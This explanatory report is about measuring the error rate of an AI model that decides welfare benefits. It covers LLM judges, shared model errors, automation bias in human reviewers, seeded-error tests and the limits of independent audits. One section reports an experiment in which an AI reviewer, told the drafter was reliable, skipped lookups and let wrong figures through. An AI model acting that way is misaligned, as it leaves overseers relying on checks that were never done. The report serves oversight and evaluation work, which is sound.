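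The number of human labels saved depends on how closely the judge's marks follow people's. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, at which the human sample is as informative as one about 1.5 times its size. The benefits judge's squared correlation is only 0.27. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it checks, no such method can cut the human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

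A sample with six errors is too small to set the weight reliably, so the office should calculate the weight from earlier months. The usual confidence intervals for this method are approximate when errors are few, so the officer should still use the exact upper bound from the human sample when signing.

### Errors that both models make

If both models read the cleaner's £640 a fortnight as weekly pay, the judge will accept the decision to stop her payment. The false-positive rate reflects such shared errors only if the office measures it on the first model's own mistakes. According to *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a judge can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss those the first model tends to make.

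Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this in November 2026, using 15 models and five collections of true and false claims. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% if their errors were independent, but 3.7% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. In the experiment, pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims, judging by their written answers. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. That share would be much lower in the benefits office, where far fewer decisions are wrong.

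Taking the judge from a different family of models is a common remedy, but it helped very little when Gorbett and colleagues tested it. They used two methods to read verdicts from the models' internal activity. With the first, choosing different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, that share rose slightly. How often each model is wrong matters at least as much as whether they are wrong together, so it is better to choose a judge for its accuracy than only because it comes from a different family.

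An office can prove some shared errors without human labels by asking both models about a claim and its opposite. If both accept "she earns more than £450 a week" and "she earns £450 a week or less", both must be wrong about one of them. This check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It would not help the cleaner, because two models that misread her payslip in the same way would each accept one claim and reject the other.

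Adding more judges does not solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on deciding how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, k judges with an average correlation of φ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones, which here is about 2.2. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same individual accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

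Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models was right less often (84.3%) than the best single model (90.5%). Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are more alike.

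### What a judge does when told the model is reliable

A judge can also miss errors because it does not check for them. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one AI model review financial briefs that another had drafted. Each brief gave nine figures from three companies' official filings, and Lijo planted an error in some briefs to see whether the reviewer would find it. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and a missed error as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

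In one test, 30% of the 40 drafts were wrong. When Lijo gave the reviewing model this error rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, the model made about seven fewer lookups per brief and none in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding a warning to treat the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped, as 26 of 40 reviews included a note that the 3% rate was unverified but no checks.

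The reviewer could find the errors, since it corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it. It was also following its instructions, because at a 3% error rate skipping the check would have cost less. The experiment is small and covers one reviewer model. Lijo had also planned to test it on the drafter's own errors, but the drafter made none in 140 briefs. A benefits office can still avoid the problem cheaply by requiring the reviewer to open the payslip in every case, logging that it did, and leaving the first model's error rate out of the reviewer's instructions.

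### Judge models and clinicians in Rwanda

Many decisions can't be checked against a filing. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied answers to medical questions from Rwandan community health workers. Six local clinicians and five judge models scored about 3,000 answers on 11 criteria, such as accuracy, possible harm and understanding of local conditions.

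The best judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, matched the clinicians on four criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. Combining the judges' scores with carefully chosen weights matched the clinicians on five criteria, but a simple average matched on only one. The judges gave almost every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, although the clinicians had found some bias. An officer with a separate error limit for disabled people should therefore calculate that group's error rate from human-checked files rather than ask a judge whether the decisions look fair.

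The judges also agreed with each other more than the clinicians did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of judges averaged 0.53, pairs of clinicians 0.32, and pairs of one judge and one clinician 0.22. An officer who saw only the judges' scores might have mistaken that consistency for accuracy.

Williams and colleagues gave the judges simple instructions and did not train them for the task, so better preparation might narrow the gap. They acknowledge that the clinicians' consensus may be wrong, and that a judge that disagrees with it may sometimes be right. Even the most expensive judge cost about $0.12 an answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician. Williams and colleagues suggest using groups of judges where imprecision is tolerable, such as for ruling out grossly unsuitable models, but think it is too early to phase out human experts.

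### Finding suspect cases and watching for change

A judge is much more useful for choosing which files people should check. Caseworkers already decide every stop, so the gain would come from checking the 18,000 continuations, of which 100 are wrong. If the judge's rates are the same for these, it will reject about 316, including 60 of the wrong ones. Checking those 316 would cost about £6,300 and prevent £36,000 in wrongful payments. A random sample of 316 continuations would contain about two errors.

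The remaining 40 errors are among the continuations that the judge accepted, so the office still needs a random sample of those. With so few errors left, the test that allows no errors in 299 files would pass in about half of months instead of one in five. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) adds that people should check more cases of the kinds where the judge predicts their verdicts poorly.

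Software can also look for errors among the cases on which two models agree. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank such cases by how likely they were to be shared errors. It ranked a shared error above a correct answer 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claim, but only 64% to 66% on unfamiliar ones. Guessing would achieve 50%. An office would therefore have to train the detector on its own files.

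The judge is also useful as an alarm. Across 20,000 decisions, chance alone will rarely move its rejection rate by more than about 0.3 percentage points from one month to the next. If the first model's error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, rejections would rise from 2.6% to about 3.8%, and the officer would notice at once. People reviewing a sample of 300 decisions could easily miss the change. After an alarm, caseworkers would have to find out whether the model, the cases or the judge had changed.

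If the rejection rate stays the same, the officer learns much less. For example, if both models still apply the old income limit after it changes in April, they will keep agreeing, and only people who check files against the new limit will find the mistake.

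## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

Caseworkers in the benefits office decide all 2,000 proposed stops, and the officer relies on them to find the 300 that are wrong. But people who check a computer's recommendations are prone to automation bias, and may disregard information that contradicts the computer. Researchers first described this in aviation, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence that it affects doctors too. The officer therefore needs to know the caseworkers' catch rate, which is the share of wrong answers they find and correct.

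### How the catch rate affects the final error rate

Reviewers correct some of the model's errors, but they also overturn some answers that were right. If the model gets E of N decisions wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the errors and wrongly overturn a share f of the correct answers, the number of errors left is

E × (1 − c) + (N − E) × f.

Suppose people review all 20,000 renewals, of which the model got 400 wrong. If they catch 60% of the errors and wrongly overturn 0.5% of the correct answers, 160 of the model's errors remain and the reviewers add 98 of their own. That makes 258 errors, or 1.29% of the batch. If they catch only 25% of the errors, 398 remain in total, two fewer than with no review. To bring the error rate to 1%, reviewers would need to catch about 74.5% of the model's errors.

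The stops need a higher catch rate. If caseworkers catch 60% of the 300 wrongful stops, the review is well worth its £40,000 cost, because it prevents about £158,000 of harm (180 × £880). But 120 households still lose their payments by mistake. That is about 6.6% of the stops that go ahead, and the officer's limit is 2%, so the officer can't sign the claim. Meeting that limit would take a catch rate of about 89%.

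*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar arrangement for the US food assistance programme, with AI flagging likely errors for staff to correct. 17 jurisdictions met their target when staff corrected 60% of the real errors the AI flagged, and 21 did when staff corrected all of them. When staff also reviewed unflagged cases as usual, these numbers rose to 24 and 27 respectively.

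### Doctors working with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice an AI system getting worse. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The AI classified nine of the first ten recordings correctly, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also showed each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further clue that something was broken.

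The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI. After that they did better than the AI, but worse than participants did before seeing its recommendations. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the AI's errors in that block, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

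Reviewers are often advised to make their own judgement first to reduce automation bias. Schlicker and colleagues had half of their participants do this, and it did not help. In the last block, 52% of this group's final answers were right, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation at the start. The group's unaided judgements were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so some of them must have had the right answer and given it up. Their confidence in those judgements fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

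Only six participants (12.5%) reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, the figure rose to 37.5%.

Of the participants, 37.5% were final-year medical students and only 23% were experienced physicians, but experience made no difference to the results. The participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. The AI's performance collapsed within 40 cases, whereas a real fault might be slower or more subtle.

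Reviewers in ordinary work may be even less likely to notice a fault, because each sees only a few cases. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. It missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false, but clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time. The benefits officer should likewise not count on caseworkers to report that the model has deteriorated. The monthly random sample is more likely to show it.

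The office could also have caseworkers decide every stop without seeing the recommendation, as they already do for the monthly sample. This would take more time, but it would prevent them from deferring to the recommendation.

### Wrong advice and contrary evidence

Experienced specialists also follow wrong advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Real systems make far fewer errors, and no patient's care depended on the ratings, so the experiment shows that bad advice can mislead radiologists but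 not how often it does so at work.

Reviewers can also miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. A small study tested ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% on their own, but only 39% when they used the AI. A caseworker may likewise be less watchful when reviewing a continuation that the benefits model has not marked as doubtful.

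Training does not remove the problem. Sánchez cites a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the course helped.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers correct themselves once they see the results of their decisions. In the study, 105 doctors each decided whether to give an invented drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After every decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered.

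The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating was 50 for both. In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still rated it 68 for one group and 47 for the other.

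Vinas and colleagues accept another explanation, that it may have been sensible for the doctors to defer to the AI. The disease and the drug were invented, and nobody had told the doctors that the AI was unproven. That would explain who got the drug better than it explains the ratings, because the doctors could have based their ratings on the recoveries they had seen.

Benefits caseworkers get much less feedback. They rarely hear what happens after they confirm a decision to stop someone's benefits, except from the minority who appeal, so somebody has to collect the outcomes and show them their mistakes.

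### When people and AI do better together

Human review can produce better results than either the person or the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people using AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

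In one study, people using an AI did better than the AI alone at one task but worse at another. When identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, which Vaccaro and colleagues offer as a hypothesis.

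Later evidence is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis of generative AI again found an average loss, but results were better in experiments where people and AI did different parts of the work. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people using GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and people using AI improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself.

The strongest practical evidence in favour comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard practice of two readings. Their reading workload fell by 44%, and no more cancers came to light between screening rounds than under standard practice. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Sánchez suggests that AI helps here because the radiologist can easily inspect the spot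 it points to, which fits Fok and Weld's argument about easy checking.

So the benefits office should measure the accuracy of its caseworkers alone, the model alone, and the two together. The results can change when the model does. If a better model got only 20 of the 2,000 stops wrong, reviewers who catch 60% of errors would miss eight and wrongly overturn about ten correct stops. Review would then cost £40,000 a month to reduce the total from 20 errors to about 18.

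### People overseeing coding agents

Software developers who supervise AI coding agents often miss errors while feeling sure of their work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

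In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but many of these checks could not have exposed the defect. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but testing a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

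A benefits caseworker could make the same mistake by confirming that the payslip shows the model's figure of £640 without checking whether that amount covers one week or two. A checklist should therefore include the errors the model is known to make.

Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Any extra alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of code came in between. The second figure is based on just six people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

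*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched agents as they worked. They often skimmed the results, and treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some relied on the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". A caseworker who has to review a medical report is similarly judging work outside their expertise.

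### Limits on reviewers' attention

Sending more cases to a reviewer can let more errors through. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a person approving an AI agent's actions. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews, called its capacity. Each review beyond that lowered its reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews and 125 proposed actions, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

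These figures follow from a pattern of fatigue that Turan assumed and did not measure in real people, so an office cannot use them to decide how many files to give each caseworker. But the office can test for fatigue itself by comparing catch rates early and late in the day, and in quiet and busy weeks.

Reviewers' skills may also change over months. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examined patients' bowels for growths called adenomas. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. Other changes over the same period could explain the drop, but it is a reason to measure the catch rate regularly, not just when the office first installs the model.

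### Cigna's bulk denials and time per case

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked whether Cigna accepted the test or treatment on each claim for the patient's diagnosis, and passed mismatches to a doctor, who could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal.

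Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and helped pay doctors faster for routine tests. It also said nobody had missed treatment as a result, because the reviews came after treatment. However, a patient could still receive the bill.

In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some claims in a lawsuit over these denials but allowed others to proceed. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to decide whether treatment is medically necessary, taking the patient's own circumstances into account. The law does not require insurers to measure how many wrong denials these professionals catch.

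The average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that the doctors did not review the claims individually. To help detect skipped reviews, the benefits office should record how long each file is open and whether the caseworker looked at the payslip.

A longer review time is weaker evidence that somebody checked properly. Participants in the coding experiment averaged 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it, but some of the extra time probably went on the repair. Those who fixed the defect also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so a count of keystrokes could make the best reviewers look idle. If the office set a minimum time, caseworkers could meet it by leaving files open.

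### How often reviewers overrule the model

How often reviewers overrule the system is easy to record, and Sánchez proposes testing this rate as a safety indicator. The rate limits the share of errors that reviewers can have caught. If caseworkers overturn only 20 of the 2,000 stops, they caught at most 20 of the 300 errors, or 7%.

A higher rate of overruling does not show that caseworkers overturned the right stops. Caseworkers who catch 60% of the wrongful stops and mistakenly overturn 0.5% of the correct ones will overturn about 188 stops in total. If they chose 188 stops at random, the rate would be the same, but they would correct only about 28 errors. The rate can also fall for a good reason, such as the model getting better. An office that sets a target for the rate will encourage caseworkers to overturn correct decisions.

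### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real cases to see whether reviewers find it. The benefits office could copy old files it has already checked, change the names, attach wrong recommendations and add the copies to the normal queue. Caseworkers should know that the office does this, but not which files it has planted. The office must remove the planted files before it sends any letters.

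Suppose caseworkers find 30 of 50 seeded errors. Their observed catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 74%, so the officer could not claim that reviewers meet the 74.5% needed for a 1% error rate across the batch. Finding 85 of 100 would support that claim, because the interval would be about 76% to 91%. With only a few seeded files per caseworker, the test can measure the team's performance but is too imprecise to rank its members.

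The result also depends on which errors the office plants. In the coding experiment, participants fixed one hidden defect 8% of the time and another 75%. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted across ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms and does not know how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

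AI judges had similar trouble with clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The best judge that scored a whole note at once distinguished a note with false content from a correct version 94% of the time, but this fell to 63% when the note was missing a fact. Guessing would achieve 50%.

Both studies tested AI systems, but people may have the same weakness, so the benefits office should plant files with a missing letter as well as files with a misread payslip. It can take most of its examples from real errors found in the monthly random sample. It should also plant correct recommendations to measure how often caseworkers wrongly overturn them.

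Planting too many errors would distort the result in another way, because caseworkers who keep coming across mistakes may start to look harder. Adding fifty planted files to 2,000 stops, of which 300 are already wrong, would hardly change how often caseworkers see mistakes, but adding fifty to the continuations that one caseworker handles in a week would change it noticeably.

### Blind second review

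A second caseworker can decide a random sample of the stops that the first has confirmed. This tests reviewers on the model's real errors, which may be quite different from planted ones. The second caseworker should not see the recommendation or the first decision, because people defer to each other as well as to machines. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

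Suppose the first caseworkers have corrected 180 wrongful stops and confirmed about 1,811 stops, 120 of them wrong. A second review of 300 confirmed stops would find about 20 errors if it missed none. Scaled up to all the confirmed stops, that gives 120 missed errors and a catch rate of 180 / (180 + 120), or 60%. But if the second caseworker also misses 40% of the errors, the review finds only about 12. The office would then estimate 72 missed errors and a catch rate of 71%, which is too high.

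The estimate is even less accurate when the whole office misunderstands a rule, because second reviewers will confirm every stop based on that mistake. Some second reviewers should therefore come from outside the team.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that these policies can do harm as well as fail. They reassure the public, so governments can adopt faulty or controversial systems without fixing them. They also shift blame from agencies and suppliers to the front-line staff who were supposed to catch the errors.

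Before an agency adopts a system, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Human involvement can serve purposes other than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several, such as giving reasons for a decision, treating the person affected with dignity and slowing a process down. A caseworker who hears a claimant's explanation may be valuable even if they catch only a modest share of errors, but this does not justify describing them as a safeguard against wrong decisions.

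The office can also accept Green's evidence and still keep the review. At a catch rate of 60%, caseworkers stop 180 of the 300 households wrongly flagged each month from losing their payments. Without the review, all 300 would lose them. Green's objection applies when the office cites the review as a reason to keep using a model that gets 15% of stops wrong.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. People and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. In the heart-sound experiment, participants using the AI did no better than the AI alone while it was reliable, and worse than people alone once it was not. The benefits office can test both standards by giving some caseworkers files without recommendations. If those caseworkers do better, the office should stop showing caseworkers the recommendations.

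## Relying on independent auditors

Most of the benefits office's evidence comes from people with a stake in the result. The supplier wants to keep the contract, and the caseworkers are measuring their own team's mistakes. An independent auditor has less reason to be lenient, and may have expertise the office lacks or access to supplier records it has never seen.

An auditor cannot supply right answers where nobody has them, such as whether the applicant would have dropped out of training. An audit also covers a past period, so it may no longer apply once the supplier updates the model. The officer still answers for the batch, so they have to read the audit report closely enough to know what the auditor concluded.

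### The Post Office and its supplier

The UK Post Office relied for years on Fujitsu's assurances about Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu supplied, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people. The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to make up any shortfall Horizon showed. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting, about 700 of them in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself.

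The Post Office's prosecutors used evidence from a Fujitsu engineer. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that the engineer had known of bugs and had not told the courts. In 2010 an internal Post Office report had set out the reasons for confidence in Horizon and argued against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have had to disclose the review in court and might have had to halt its prosecutions.

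In 2012 the Post Office brought in outside accountants, Second Sight. Their interim report of July 2013 described two defects that had affected 76 branches. They had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, but had reported on only four cases. The Post Office stressed the second finding in public and ended Second Sight's work in 2015.

The High Court finally examined the system in *Bates v Post Office (No 6)* (2019). It found that the original version was "not remotely robust", that bugs could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of the remaining convictions.

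Fujitsu knew more about Horizon's faults than anyone else, and had a commercial reason to play them down. The benefits officer's supplier may be in the same position, so the officer should ask it for a full list of known faults, but should not treat a short list as proof that the model works. Second Sight reported that it had "so far" found no evidence of systemic problems with Horizon. That qualification deserved more attention than it got, because an auditor who has found no problem may have checked very little.

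### What the auditor's wording means

Accountants have standard wording for this difference. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board sets out two levels of assurance in a standard called ISAE 3000, which covers subjects other than past financial statements. Another standard, ISRS 4400, covers work that gives no assurance at all. If an auditor examined the claim that no more than 2% of April's stops were wrong, the reports might read like this:

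| Kind of report | What the auditor does | How the result might read | What the officer may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low | "In our opinion, the office's statement is fairly stated, in all material respects" | The claim is very probably true, within the scope of the report |
| Limited assurance | Does less work, often mainly interviews and analysis of records | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is materially wrong" | A limited search found no sign that the claim is false |
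| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out steps agreed with the client and reports what each one found | "We compared 50 decisions with the payslips. Two differed." | Two of those 50 decisions differed |

Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance, but ISAE 3000 does not attach a percentage to it. The officer should ask how the auditor interpreted "material". If the auditor regarded half a percentage point as immaterial, the opinion is compatible with an error rate of 2.5%.

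Limited assurance varies much more. ISAE 3000 allows it to range from slightly more than trivial to just below reasonable assurance. Suppose the auditor interviews the caseworkers, recalculates the office's figures and decides 20 randomly chosen stops afresh. The present model, with 15% of its stops wrong, would fail that check 96% of the time. But a model with 5% wrong would have all 20 correct more than a third of the time, so a clean report would be weak evidence that a model meets a 2% limit.

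In the third kind of report, the auditor leaves it to the officer to judge whether 50 files were enough and whether the payslip was the right document to compare. If the 50 files were a random sample, two errors give an upper bound of about 12% on the error rate. Such a report can still be very useful to an officer who knows exactly which facts are missing. ISRS 4400 does not require auditors to be independent, so the officer should check what the report states about their independence.

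Auditors can also qualify an opinion with the words "except for". For example, an opinion on all April stops "except for handwritten renewals" gives no assurance about the 400 renewals in the separate queue. An officer who reads only the first line might miss the exception.

### Certificates for managing AI

A supplier may offer a certificate instead of an audit of its model's decisions. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. Certification bodies audit organisations against it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those bodies, including what their auditors must know about AI.

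The auditor checks whether the organisation assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, assigns responsibility for them, monitors how they perform and acts on problems. To do this, the auditor conducts interviews and reviews a sample of internal records, but does not go through 149 stopped payments and work out from the payslips whether each person still qualified.

The organisation also sets its own objectives and decides which risks to accept. A supplier could find that 15% of its model's stops are wrong, record this as an accepted risk and plan to reach 12% next year. If it followed its procedures, it could in principle obtain the same certificate as a supplier whose model gets 1% wrong. The international rules for certification bodies forbid a company from putting its management-system mark on a product, because buyers might think that somebody had tested the product.

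A certificate is still worth having. A supplier that tracks changes and investigates complaints is more likely to notice when a new version of its model starts misreading payslips. It should also have records the officer can ask for, such as the impact assessment, the latest monitoring results and a list of unfixed problems. The officer should check that the certificate covers the team that makes the benefits model. Certificates usually last three years and auditors visit at least once a year, but a supplier can change its model many times between visits.

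### New York City's hiring audits

Auditors can also test a system's results without finding its error rate. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen job candidates or choose employees for promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and that they must publish a summary and notify candidates.

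The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and then the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

*Null Compliance* (2024) points out that impact ratios measure only one type of bias, against a narrow set of groups. Impact ratios also do not measure whether the tool chose the right people. An employer who picked candidates by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1.

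The benefits model could pass such an audit too. Suppose the month's renewals divide into two groups of 10,000, and the model stops 1,000 payments in each. The impact ratio is exactly 1, even if 250 of the stops in the first group (25%) are wrong and only 50 in the second (5%).

Few employers publish audits. For *Null Compliance*, student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024 and found 44 reports, which included audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that over 98% of those companies use hiring software, though the law does not cover all such software. It is hard to know how many employers without a published audit broke the law because, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, companies essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers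 them. An employer may conclude that its tool does not influence decisions enough to count, and outsiders cannot easily check whether that is true.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city department responsible had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

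The department's silence would have given an employer very little assurance. The Comptroller's check resembles a blind second review of the stops that caseworkers confirmed, and it shows why a regulator's reviewers need their work checked this way as much as a benefits office does.

### METR's assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, has had much deeper access to AI companies than outside auditors usually get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR considered this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if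 the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

People who repeat a finding can easily leave out these limits. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but omitted that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks. A benefits officer who receives a one-line summary of an audit should therefore ask for the full report.

METR described its working conditions in unusual detail, so its assessment is a good example of how to question any audit:

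| Question | METR's assessment of Anthropic | What the benefits officer could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | METR took no payment, but used free access to Anthropic's models | Does the supplier pay the auditor, and can it end the contract? |
| What access did the auditor have? | About 15 interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use | Did the auditor open original files or only the supplier's summaries? |
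| Which version did the auditor examine? | Several models, including some that Anthropic had not released | Was it version 4.2, with this office's settings? |
| What period does the audit cover? | Work from 12 August to 29 October 2026, comparing recent progress with earlier rates | Does it include any month under the new income limit? |
| What did the auditor leave out? | Most of the evidence METR found most informative, and a planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety | Did it cover scanned and handwritten renewals? |
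| Who could veto or edit the report? | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so | Can the supplier remove findings before the office sees them? |

The question about versions should cover the whole system. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, notes that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of the software around it (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In the benefits office, that software includes the program that scans payslips.

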